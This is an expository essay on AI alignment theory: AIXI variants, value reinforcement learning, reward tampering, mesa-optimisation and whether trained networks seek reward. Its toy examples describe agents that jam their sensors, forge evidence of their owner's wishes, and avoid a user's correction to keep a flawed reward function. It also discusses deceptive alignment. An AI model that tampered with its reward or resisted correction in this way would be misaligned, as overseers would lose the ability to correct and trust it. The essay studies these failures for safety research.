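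The designer does have to write $P(u\mid h)$, the rule for what counts as evidence about the owner's wishes. Suppose the rule treats any message from his account as conclusive. The agent can then send itself a message from that account asking for stamps, make 12 of them and score 12. Under value learning, the agent has an incentive to forge evidence instead of reward. Everitt and Hutter find the same weakness in the most straightforward versions of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions, and apprenticeship learning, in which the agent can ask a person what to do.

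The variants of AIXI that appeared on LessWrong in 2012 and 2013 were attempts to solve the problem by changing its formula. Heinisch pictures AIXI as watching some bars on a screen. The agent will use any means to raise the bars as high as possible, but it can't connect them to any pattern in the world. She proposed a utility function over histories to make that connection.

Mennen, in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, replies that this doesn't really solve the problem, because the function still depends on what the agent can see and not on what is going on outside it. Suppose that two programs both fit the agent's history. In one of them a diamond lies in a vault. In the other the vault is empty and a photograph of the diamond covers the camera. The percepts are identical, so a function of the history has to give both the same value. Mennen therefore lets the utility depend on the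 program itself, and scores a policy $\pi$ by

$$\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,u(q,\pi)$$

where the sum covers the programs that fit the history so far. A program and a policy together determine everything that happens, including what no camera shows, so $u$ can now value the diamond and ignore the photograph.

This makes $u$ hard to write. The programs are arbitrary code in which no variable is labelled "diamond", and $u$ has to recognise a diamond in each of them. Some programs that fit the history probably contain no diamond at all, because a short program may predict the percepts correctly with an approximation that leaves out the thing the utility function is about. Heinisch had called pattern recognition the really hard question, and in Mennen's variant it arises again for every computable world.

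### Scoring a learned model

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* makes the recognition problem smaller by giving the agent one model of the world to search. The agent first learns which program best explains its history. That program, $q_0$, is the one with the highest value of $P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$, where $\rho$ favours short programs. Only then does the agent compute utility, from the internal states $z$ that the model may have gone through:

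$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q_0)\,u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Hibbard took the idea from his own experience. His dogs are out of sight and he can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because they are. His satisfaction depends on his model of the dogs rather than on what he currently observes. A film about happy dogs would not make him more satisfied, because he knows it is a film.

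He tests the proposal in two tiny worlds. In the simpler one, a hidden switch holds its position for four steps and then takes a new position at random. The agent sees the switch through a sensor and scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next position. It can also take over the sensor and make it display anything. If the agent only observes, it is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. If it permanently overrides the sensor, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

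In the other world, the agent has to guess the value of a variable it can't observe from two that it can. The three follow a regular cycle, but at every step there is a 1 per cent chance that the pattern breaks. The agent needs fresh observations to notice a break, and Hibbard proves that it won't use the delusion box. He concedes that if the world were fully predictable, an agent that had learned the pattern would gain nothing from further observation. Both examples also favor the proposal because they score the agent for correct guesses, which depend mostly on observing the world accurately.

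Hibbard accepts that the designer has to know something about the world beforehand. The utility function starts out as a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and the agent has to match it to some structure in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. He thinks the approach should work for agents built to act in the physical world, where people can describe what they care about in words and pictures, but not in arbitrary environments. He says he has shown this by example but has not proved it for any broad class of agents.

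Everitt and Hutter supply the missing condition. They split the state of the world into the state of the agent's sensors and an inner state $\check s$ that contains everything else, such as the position on the chessboard. If the utility function depends only on the inner state, then the value of an action is

$$V_u(a)=\sum_{\check s}B(\check s\mid a)\,u(\check s)$$

where $B$ gives the agent's probabilities. The sensors have dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by altering them.

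Without that condition, a function of the world's state offers no protection, because the sensor's reading is part of that state. An agent whose utility function is "the sensor reads 1" would jam its sensor at once. (Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter that his functions differ in spirit from theirs, though they think a similar argument covers both.) The designer must therefore identify the chessboard, not the picture of it, in the agent's own representation. Everitt and Hutter warn that this may be very hard when the representation is opaque, as it is in a neural network.

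### Using reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter wanted to keep the convenience of reward, which lets people steer an agent without writing a utility function. Their value reinforcement learning treats the reward as evidence about the true utility function. A judge looks at the state of the world and issues a reward equal to its true utility. The agent sees the reward only through its sensors, which it may have altered. It scores an action by

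$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

Here $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the sensors will then show reward $r$. $C(u\mid s,r)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function, given that the agent has seen $r$ in $s$.

On its own, this formula does not stop the agent from being a reward maximiser. After seeing a reward of 1 in some state, the agent keeps only the functions that give that state a value of 1. The remaining functions all match the observed reward, so the sum over $u$ equals $r$, and maximising it is the same as maximising reward.

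Everitt and Hutter show the consequence with a chess-playing agent that can either keep the game neutral or lose it. The agent assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct utility function, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to a wrong one, under which a loss is worth +1. A neutral game is worth 0 under both. The agent's best plan is to lose on purpose with its reward sensor jammed at 1. A reward of 1 for a lost game is possible only under the wrong function, so the agent expects to become certain of that function and scores the plan at 1.

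Their cure restricts which actions the agent may consider. An action is admissible only if, for every state $s$ that it might lead to and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The left side is the probability that the agent's sensors will show $r$. The right side is the total prior probability of the utility functions that assign $r$ to that state. With the sensor jammed, the agent is certain to see a 1 after losing, but the functions that value a loss at 1 have a total probability of only 1/3. The two sides differ, so jamming is inadmissible. Losing with working sensors is admissible and scores 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3. Keeping the game neutral scores 0, so the agent chooses that.

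For admissible actions in general, Everitt and Hutter prove that the score reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears, so the agent has no incentive to manipulate it, but it still learns from each reward it receives. The paper compares this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change your belief that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Someone who decides to look while holding a picture of milk in front of his eyes has ensured that he will see milk whether or not the fridge contains any.

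The test only requires the agent to compare two of its own probabilities. The designer avoids the difficult work of listing every action that counts as wireheading, or reading the agent's internal representation to check whether it has tampered with its sensors. Everitt and Hutter also tried the test in a toy program with 20 states, which combined five inner states with four sensor conditions. The ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum of 3. The restricted agent calculated its probabilities for ten candidate utility functions from two states known to be free of tampering. Under most settings, its admissible actions then led only to states with working sensors.

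The test can miss some delusions, such as one that swaps the readings for 1 and −1 when both were equally likely beforehand. Everitt and Hutter reply that the agent has no reason to make such a swap, and they expect self-delusion to be rare when it isn't rewarded. The theory has two larger gaps. It covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and it requires the designer to supply prior probabilities for the utility functions, which must agree with the agent's other beliefs whenever the sensors are working. Everitt and Hutter describe the result as a tentative starting point.

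They reject a simpler design, in which the agent maximises whichever mixture of utility functions it currently believes in and updates the mixture after every reward. Its goal would then change slightly at each step. Since each change would lead it to work towards something other than its current goal, the agent would have a reason to prevent the updates, and in the extreme case it would remove its own ability to learn.

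### When the agent can change its own objective

An agent that can rewrite its program might also rewrite its utility function into one that is easier to satisfy. Hibbard proves in *Model-based Utility Functions* that it won't, under some conditions. Suppose a paperclip collector considers becoming a stamp collector. It judges the change by its current function, which counts paperclips, and it predicts that a stamp collector would make fewer of them. The proof assumes that the environment can't alter the agent's program and that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

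A reward maximiser has no such protection. Its future score depends on whatever computes its rewards then, so it can gain by interfering now. Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as an agent inappropriately influencing the process that produces its reward. They distinguish between the reward function the user intended, the one that is running, and the reward the agent observes. An agent tampers with the function if it changes the running function, interferes with the feedback that trains it, or avoids the user's corrections. It tampers with the input if it feeds the function false information, as when a self-driving car exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived. They don't count reward gaming, in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well but leaves the process alone, as tampering.

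Their main remedy for function tampering goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who met the problem in designing self-rewriting agents. At time $k$ a standard agent chooses actions to maximise the sum on the left below, and the modified agent maximises the sum on the right:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

$S_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, and $\Theta_t$ is the reward function in use at that time. The standard agent scores each future state by the reward function that will be in use then, while the modified agent scores them all by the one in use now. Installing a more generous function tomorrow therefore doesn't raise the modified agent's total score. Everitt and colleagues call this rule current-RF (reward function) optimisation.

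The rule does not specify how the agent regards its own future actions, and this matters a great deal. Everitt and colleagues show this in a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. If the agent passes the user's tile, the user corrects the mistake. Two other tiles let the agent flip the rewards itself.

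| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Standard reward maximiser | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, allowing for its effect on later choices | Avoids the user and the reward tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current function, planning as if it would never change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the reward tiles, and collects diamonds |
| Learner that treats the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

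The rock collector foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, so it protects its mistaken function from the user. Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter analysed agents of this kind in 2016 and called them "realistic". Such agents leave the reward tiles alone, but they still tamper with the function by avoiding correction. Scoring the future by today's function is therefore not enough by itself to prevent tampering. The agent in the third row plans as if its current function will always guide its actions. This false assumption makes it correctable, because it sees no reason to avoid the user and walks past. Everitt and colleagues say that the choice between these designs depends on whether it matters more to protect the function from accidents or to let the user change it.

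Ordinary learning algorithms may already differ in this way. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some forms of SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, take future changes into account. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available at each point, may naturally ignore them.

Everitt and colleagues list the assumptions behind these results. The reward function must influence the world only through the agent's actions. If others could inspect the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For agents that account for future changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction. The learner in the last row has an incentive to get more information about what the user wants, and nothing in the formula rules out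 forceful interrogation.

Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea to prevent input tampering, computing the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward function that counts the diamonds in view rewards the agent for the pictures, but one based on the agent's beliefs doesn't, because the agent believes that they are pictures. The function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent can get more reward by adopting beliefs that the function misinterprets. Everitt and colleagues find that many of the designs can be combined, and that under reasonable assumptions the combined agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering.

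### A division of labour

All these cures change what the agent's score depends on, and value reinforcement learning also changes which actions the agent may score. The argument in each case is that the agent won't tamper because tampering would not earn a higher score. This assumes that the agent will choose its actions by that score. Everitt and Hutter list what the designer must specify for each kind of agent: a utility function for the utility maximiser, a rule of evidence for the value learner, and prior probabilities over utility functions for their own design. They don't include getting the agent to act on these. Everitt and colleagues make the assumption true by definition, since they use "RL agent" for any agent that optimises a reward signal.

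Everitt and colleagues deliberately focus "solely on outer alignment". A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues had divided the safety problem into outer alignment, which concerns the objective that developers use in training, and inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system pursues that objective.

There is a good case for dividing the work like this. Someone who knew exactly how to instil goals, but chose reward maximisation as the goal, would still build the chess player that jams its own sensors. Somebody therefore has to find out which goals are safe to instil. The formal results also hold however capable the agent becomes. Everitt and colleagues don't expect practical defences, such as isolating or encrypting the reward process, to hold in the same way, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around them.

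The division works less well for the cures than for the diagnosis. Designers can learn what to avoid from Ring and Orseau's result without knowing how to build the agent. But most of the cures are rules for the agent's own planning, such as judging future outcomes by its current utility function, or discarding any action for which two probabilities disagree. A programmer can write such a rule into a planner, but developers who train a network can't write it in directly and have to hope that training produces a system that follows it. Everitt and colleagues say an important next step is to turn their principles into practical algorithms and test whether these behave as intended. Critics doubt the more basic assumption that a network trained by reward will try to get reward at all.

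## The view that setting an objective does not make an agent hold it

Developers who train a network by reward set it an objective in the sense that they choose what earns the reward. Critics of the older theory argue that this choice doesn't determine what the finished network will pursue. Training changes the network until it scores well, and many different networks would score well. Some might be trying to get reward, some to do the task, and others might not be trying to do anything.

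### What a reward does to a network

In policy-gradient training, a common way of training a network by reward, the policy gives each available action a probability and then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. Once the reward arrives, the training algorithm changes the network's weights, which are the numbers that determine its outputs. In the simplest version, the weights $\theta$ change by

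$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability the network gave to the action $a$ it took in situation $s$. The gradient, $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change in the weights raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. $R$ is the reward, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. OpenAI's tutorial *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes the key idea as raising the probabilities of actions that lead to a higher return (total reward) and lowering the probabilities of actions that lead to a lower return.

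Take the smallest possible policy, which has two actions, "left" and "right", and one weight for each. The probability of "right" is

$$\pi(\text{right})=\frac{e^{w_R}}{e^{w_L}+e^{w_R}}$$

Both weights start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. Suppose the policy picks "right" and receives a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the weight of the chosen action and −0.5 for the other. Multiplying each by the reward and the learning rate gives the update, so $w_R$ becomes 0.05 and $w_L$ becomes −0.05. The probability of "right" rises to about 0.525. A reward of 0 would have left both weights unchanged. A second rewarded "right" raises the probability to about 0.549, and reaching 0.9 takes roughly fifty rewarded "right" choices in total.

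Many versions of the algorithm first subtract the average reward so far from each reward. If that average is 0.5, a reward of 1 counts as 0.5 and raises the probability from 0.5 to only about 0.512. A reward of 0 counts as −0.5 and lowers the probability to about 0.488.

In all these cases, the reward is a multiplier in the update, and the policy doesn't receive it as an input. The policy's choice depends on the situation and the weights, so if the developers disconnect the reward after training, the policy will go on choosing "right" as often as before. AIXI, by contrast, receives the reward as part of every percept and ranks its plans by the rewards it predicts.

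This shows only that a trained policy can act without consulting reward. Developers can feed a network its past rewards as an input, which might make it more likely to acquire a goal about reward. Even a network that never sees its reward might form a belief about it, much as Hibbard believed his dogs were in the kitchen without seeing them. What the trained weights compute determines whether the network forms such a belief and acts on it.

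### A corridor with the door on the right

Suppose we train two networks to walk down a corridor. Each starts in the middle, the door is always at the right-hand end, and going through it earns a reward of 1. One network might learn the rule "go right" and the other "go to the door". Both would take the same steps and earn the same reward in every run, so their rewards would give us no reason to prefer one to the other, and more runs in the same corridor wouldn't help.

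If we move the door to the left end, the second network still earns 1 per run, but the first walks to a blank wall. Both are as competent as they were in training. The designers wanted the network to go to the door and rewarded it correctly every time, so they made no mistake in the reward rule.

They can prevent this failure by putting the door on the left in some of the training runs. If they do so in one run out of a hundred, "go right" averages 0.99 and "go to the door" averages 1, so training can favor the second rule, though only slightly. But the network might instead learn "go to the brown rectangle", which also averages 1 as long as the corridor has no brown cupboard. Or it might learn "make the sensor above the door register a pass", a reward-seeking rule that fits the training runs just as well. The example therefore doesn't count against the claim that trained networks seek reward,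 but it does show that the claim needs support beyond the network's good record.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives a similar example, in which an agent learns to find the doors in mazes where every door is red. If it later enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go to the doors, the red objects, or neither. The paper calls the general problem unidentifiability, meaning that the training environment doesn't contain enough information to tell the candidate objectives apart.

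They add a less obvious case, in which the source of the reward can be worked out but training can't use that information. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent gets its reward when the lamp is on. Anyone watching could tell from the ten-second delay that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants lamplight will both press as often as they can. Training depends only on the agents' output, which is the same for both. Better records of training would therefore not be enough to ensure that the agent wants the right thing.

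### Optimised for one thing, optimising for another

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between what a system is optimised *to do* and what, if anything, it optimises *for*. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because someone searched through possible designs and chose one that does, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. They call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on how it works, so we can't tell just from its good results.

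Training involves at least one optimiser, the learning algorithm, which searches through possible weights. They call it the base optimiser and its criterion the base objective. If the network it finds is also an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word that they take to mean "below") and its criterion the mesa-objective. For a network that plans perfectly, they summarise the relationship in two lines:

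$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big),\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big)$$

On the left, the learning algorithm picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$. On the right, the network with those weights picks the policy that scores best on its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. The developers write only $O_{\text{base}}$, which scores the policy without evaluating $O_{\text{mesa}}$. A mesa-optimiser pursues $O_{\text{mesa}}$ because that is the function it maximises.

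In these terms, outer alignment is the match between the base objective and what the programmers want, and inner alignment is the match between the base objective and the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned if the two objectives agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. They illustrate several ways this can happen, using examples of robots that all learn to clean well in training.

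| What the robot optimises for | Why it cleans in training | What it may do later |
|---|---|---|
| Number of times it has swept a dusty floor | Sweeping a dusty floor cleans it | Scatter the dust and sweep again |
| Amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner | The floor is the easiest source of dust | Vacuum the soil out of a plant pot |
| As little stuff in existence as possible | It wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt | Stop cleaning when it learns better |

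The last robot cleans because it is mistaken, so it would do the job worse if it knew more. Hubinger and colleagues worry most about another case, deceptive alignment, in which the system understands the base objective but serves it during training only to further its own goals.

They don't claim that every trained network is an optimiser. In their view, a network that plays noughts and crosses has no need to search, since a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. They use a toy model to argue that search becomes more useful as situations become more varied. Suppose a network faces $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a budget $P$ of optimisation power, measured in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It costs $f(x)$ to produce a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself in each situation. Training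 spreads the rest of the budget over all $N$ situations, so the best choice is

$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

For an invented example, let $P$ be 100 and $f(x)$ be $x^2$. With 2 situations, the best $x$ is 1, so training does almost all the work in advance. With 10 situations it is 5, and with 20 or more it is 10, which uses the entire budget on the ability to search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They argued from theory because they expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and because nobody had a definition of "optimiser" precise enough to make it easy to check whether a given network is one.

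This leaves their framework open to the objection that real networks may contain nothing as tidy as a search over plans. Vladimir Mikulik, a co-author, partly concedes this in an informal essay adapted from a talk, where he treats "optimiser" as a metaphor for being directed at a goal. He later wrote that calling the main idea mesa-optimisation had been a mistake and that he would now prefer something like "learned goal-directedness". The worry applies to any system that competently pursues something. The "go right" network shows how such a system's competence could carry over to a new corridor when the intended goal doesn't.

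Mikulik summarised the argument in the slogan "utility is not reward". By "utility" he loosely means whatever goal the trained system pursues, and by "reward" the signal that trained it. Dewey drew a different distinction, between an agent that maximises reward and one that maximises a utility function. Both of Dewey's agents plan using an objective that their designer chose. A programmer can write a planner that maximises a utility function without any training, and a trained network might learn reward as its goal.

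Mikulik argues that even if an objective were proven entirely safe to optimise, someone would still have to get the network to hold that objective rather than another that does equally well in training. He also suggests that the two-step plan, in which the reward matches the human goal and the network's goal matches the reward, may be unnecessary, because developers ultimately care about the network's goal and might find a reward that produces the right goal without expressing it. He doesn't know how this would work in practice.

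### Turner's argument about credit assignment

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, extended the argument in 2022. He claimed that trained agents will not, in general, come to care mainly about reward, and that reward is the wrong kind of thing to be a goal. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. This definition is behavioural, so an agent could meet it without having any internal representation of reward.

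Turner's argument for the first claim concerns credit assignment, the part of learning that works out which thoughts and actions led to a reward and makes them more likely in similar situations. In the two-action policy, the gradient does this. Turner imagines someone going out for pizza with friends. On the way, they think that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see the others, and at the till they take out a wallet. The pizza tastes good, and credit assignment strengthens those thoughts and actions. If they had been thinking "this pizza will be so rewarding", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought instead, making them a little more like a person who acts for the sake of reward. The same reward can therefore produce different motives, depending on the thoughts and actions that led to it.

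Turner then applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The button makes the training algorithm update the robot's network, so he suggests replacing "reward", which implies pleasure, with "cognition-updater". If the robot learns what the button does, it can predict that pressing the button would make it more likely to do so again, but Turner sees no reason for it to want that. Its training has strengthened whatever led it to notice rubbish and pick it up, and thoughts about the button played no part.

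One objection is that the robot might have been thinking about reward from early on. Turner originally answered that if it worked in a blue room, it might equally well have been thinking that putting rubbish away makes the wall blue, and that nobody had given a reason to single out reward. In 2025 he acknowledged that he had overlooked pretraining. Developers now usually train a language model on a huge amount of text before they train it by reward, so it can have thoughts about reward from the start, and reward training may well strengthen them. He says the question is an empirical one.

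He also limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. He grants that AIXI would seek reward but doubts that this tells us much about trained systems. He has withdrawn his original statement that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, because that isn't true in general. He now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

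The two-action policy makes it easier to assess the second claim, that reward doesn't encode a goal at all. Adding 1 to the utility of every outcome never changes which action an expected-utility maximiser prefers. But adding 1 to every reward turns an unrewarded "left" into a rewarded one, so choosing it raises the probability of "left" to 0.525 instead of leaving it unchanged. In a single update, then, a reward does behave differently from a utility.

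But the extra 1 cancels out when the updates are averaged over both actions. With rewards of 1 for "right" and 0 for "left", the weight of "right" rises by 0.05 or stays the same, an average increase of 0.025. With rewards of 2 and 1, it rises by 0.1 or falls by 0.05, which also averages 0.025. The average update points towards higher expected reward in both cases, which is a good reason to keep calling reward the objective of the learning *algorithm*. Chris van Merwijk, Hubinger's co-author, replied similarly. He agreed that reward affects behaviour only by changing the network and doesn't encode the network's goal, but asked what else follows from refusing to call it an objective. He considered the rest a matter of terminology.

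Some of Turner's readers thought he was correcting a mistake that few experts made. Hubinger pointed out that the 2019 paper stated very explicitly that nobody knew how to get an agent to optimise a specified reward function, and said that most serious alignment researchers had since understood this. Turner answered that he had believed the opposite himself, even after his doctorate, and that he kept meeting researchers who accepted the point when asked but then reasoned as if it were false. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* narrows his claim to one that most of his critics could accept, which is that a policy trained by current methods does not *necessarily* act to maximise the reward function.

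### Does selecting for reward produce reward-seekers?

Turner disputes the argument that, because training keeps what earns reward, we might expect it to produce agents that seek reward. He points out that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, so by the same reasoning people should try to maximise the number of copies of their genes, which they mostly don't. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with it. If the agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reward, reaching the goal and reaching red objects.

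The reply is correct only if reward always matches task completion. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the two differ unless developers take extraordinary care to make the reward perfect. Suppose that in 5 of every 100 runs in the corridor, a light flashes and a faulty sensor gives the reward for touching the left-hand wall instead of going through the door. A network that always goes through the door is rewarded in 95 runs, while one that does whatever it predicts the sensor will reward is rewarded in all 100. As long as the network sometimes touches the wall when the light flashes, the updates will make it do so more often. Christiano therefore expects training to favour "do what I expect to be rewarded" over "do the task" in any system that understands its situation well.

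A network could also earn 100 with the rule "go to the door, unless the light flashes". It wouldn't be thinking about reward, but when the light flashed it would choose reward without doing the task, which is the choice that defines a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. An imperfect reward can train this choice directly. But a network following this rule couldn't exploit a new fault that came without a flashing light. So the evidence from training might show that a network acts as if it sought reward in familiar situations, but not what it would do in an unfamiliar one.

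Turner says that a higher score gives a reason to expect an outcome without explaining how training gets there. The policy must first try the better-paid action. If it would press its own reward button only once in a million steps, a training run of 100,000 steps has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no press at all, and the size of the reward makes no difference. Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms arrive at the best policy, but Turner notes that the conditions of these theorems don't hold for an agent in the real world, which would soon destroy itself if it tried every action. (OpenAI's one-sentence description of policy gradients ends "until you arrive at the optimal policy", which is the step in dispute.)

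He also thinks a sufficiently intelligent agent would deliberately avoid the button. A robot that cares about putting rubbish in the bin can predict that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and that less rubbish would then end up there. Hibbard reasoned the same way about a paperclip collector that considers collecting stamps. The argument is sound for an agent that already has a stable goal and plans ahead, so it doesn't explain how the agent got that goal. Such avoidance also can't protect against an imperfect reward early in training, before the agent can foresee what an update will do.

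Exploration matters less when the model already has the relevant ability. In *Appendices without specific countermeasures the easiest path to transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra challenges sceptics to first show that a pre-trained model can do something, such as recognise the colour red. They should then describe a procedure that seems to select for using that ability, such as rewarding the model whenever it approaches a red object, and correctly predict that the model will do some other particular thing instead, such as approach purple objects. She expects most people, including those much less worried about AI than she is, to think this would be very hard.

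The same reasoning suggests that if a language model can predict what its graders will like, rewarding it for pleasing them will lead it to use those predictions. This is a good argument about the model's abilities but a weaker one about its goals, because the model could use its predictions whether pleasing the graders is its goal or a means to another goal.

Christiano also disputes the comparison with evolution. He says people have a fairly strong desire for healthy, successful grandchildren, and that further selection would make it stronger. Hubinger and colleagues likewise offer evolution only as an evocative analogy that wouldn't survive close scrutiny. Evolution does show that selecting for something need not produce a creature that pursues it, but we can't infer from it how often training will have the same result. Evolution acts on genes that build a brain, while training adjusts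 a network's weights directly.

### Which goals result

Even if all of this is right, it explains how a network's goal can differ from the reward but doesn't let developers predict which goal they will get. Hubinger and colleagues say there is no complete theory of what makes a mesa-optimiser pseudo-aligned. Turner says he has relatively little idea what a network will come to care about after a given pattern of rewards. He guesses that agents will mainly value things that accompanied reward during training, with reward itself as a weaker, secondary value.

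Hubinger and colleagues offer partial predictions about which goals training will produce. They expect it to favour goals that are simple to represent, and since far more unintended objectives than intended ones fit the training data, some of the unintended ones will usually be simpler. They also expect training to favour proxies that are easier to act on than the intended goal. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of having children twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can skip the calculation. Penalising a network for slow computation might make it less likely to plan at all, but would favour proxies more strongly if it did plan.

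Turner concludes that developers should stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise and concentrate on how to build good motives in the network. Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, considers this an overcorrection. He argues that developers have few tools as powerful as choosing what to reward, and that a reasonable working hypothesis is that rewarding a model for lying will make it less honest. Turner accepts this for obviously bad behaviour, but he doubts that anyone knows how to tell whether a more elaborate reward scheme is an improvement, since that depends on its effect on the network.

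In the corridor, a preference for simplicity seems to favour "go right", because a network can follow that rule without recognising a door. But "go to the door" might be just as easy for a network that had already learned from millions of photographs what doors look like. The reward rule is the same for both networks, so to predict where either will go when the door moves, developers also need to know what that network had learned beforehand and how training changed it.

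## What a model with a given utility function cannot represent

AIXI's formula has a single term for both the objective designers set and the one the agent pursues, so it can't describe the two networks in the corridor. People disagree about how much this matters, but they can more easily agree on what the formula leaves out, because we can try to write down each missing piece.

### From the objective set to the objective pursued

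Let $O$ be the objective that the designers set. Let $D$ be everything else that goes into training, such as the situations the network meets and the weights it starts with. Training turns these into a policy $\pi$, and the policy pursues some goal $g$:

$$\pi=T(O,D),\qquad g=G(\pi)$$

The first map, $T$, is the training procedure. The second, $G$, stands for whatever makes a policy pursue one goal and not another. Specification succeeds if $O$ matches what the designers want, and instillation succeeds if $g$ matches $O$.

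In AIXI, $T$ writes $O$ into the bracket and computes the best action, and the goal is $O$ by definition. So $G(T(O,D))=O$ for every objective and all data. Data change the agent's expectations but never its goal. In the corridor, both networks had the same $O$, but a difference in $D$ could have been enough to give them different goals.

Adding $T$ to the model means describing how a particular training procedure turns data and rewards into weights. This is hard in general, but developers wrote the procedure and can run it as often as their budget allows. They have no such procedure for $G$. Hubinger and colleagues define a mesa-objective only for networks that search for high-scoring plans, whereas $G$ must also assign a value to the network that merely goes right, even if that value is "no goal".

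### Many functions fit one behaviour

A policy's behaviour alone does not determine its goal, because the same choices can maximise many different utility functions.

Some differences between utility functions don't affect an agent's choices. If $u$ counts paperclips, then $2u+3$ ranks all gambles in the same order. A planner that scores action A at 6 and action B at 4 under $u$ would score them at 15 and 11 under $2u+3$, and would still choose A.

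Different utility functions can agree on every choice we have seen a planner make and disagree on others. Suppose option A offers two more paperclips than option B, and only B offers stamps. If the planner picks A when B offers 5 stamps, we learn only that it values a stamp at no more than 0.4 of a paperclip. If it switches to B when B offers 25 stamps, a stamp must be worth at least 0.08 of a paperclip to it. More choices between paperclips and stamps would narrow this range, but we would still learn nothing about how the planner values staples.

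Beliefs complicate matters further, because a choice depends on both probabilities and values. The paperclip owner generated thousands of programs at random and kept one. If we see that program choose a 0.3 chance of 10 paperclips over 4 paperclips for certain, at least three explanations fit the choice.

| Explanation | What would make it take the 4 paperclips |
|---|---|
| It counts paperclips but believes the chance is above 0.4 | Learning that the chance is 0.3 |
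| It knows the chance but values 10 paperclips five times as much as 4 | A chance below 0.2 |
| It follows the rule "take the gamble" | Nothing |

Further tests would separate these three. But even a complete record of what a policy does in every possible situation doesn't determine its utility function. For any policy $\pi$ that doesn't choose at random, and any fixed length of life, define

$$u_\pi(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is the one } \pi \text{ takes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

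Everitt and colleagues used a utility function that rewards one chosen policy, so that the policy maximises the function. The same construction works for every policy, including "go right" and "take the gamble". Every policy also maximises a function that gives all histories the same value, since no action can then do better than another.

We could insist on the simplest function that fits. This counts against $u_\pi$, which has the whole policy written into it. It does much less to separate a planner that likes paperclips from one that hates them and always picks the worst option available:

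$$\arg\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[u\mid a]=\arg\min_a\,\mathbb{E}[-u\mid a]$$

The two descriptions are almost equally long and predict the same choices. Yet someone who wanted to help the agent get what it values would give it paperclips under one description and take them away under the other. We dismiss the perverse planner because we assume that agents try to get what they want, but the agent's choices alone can't establish this assumption about how it plans.

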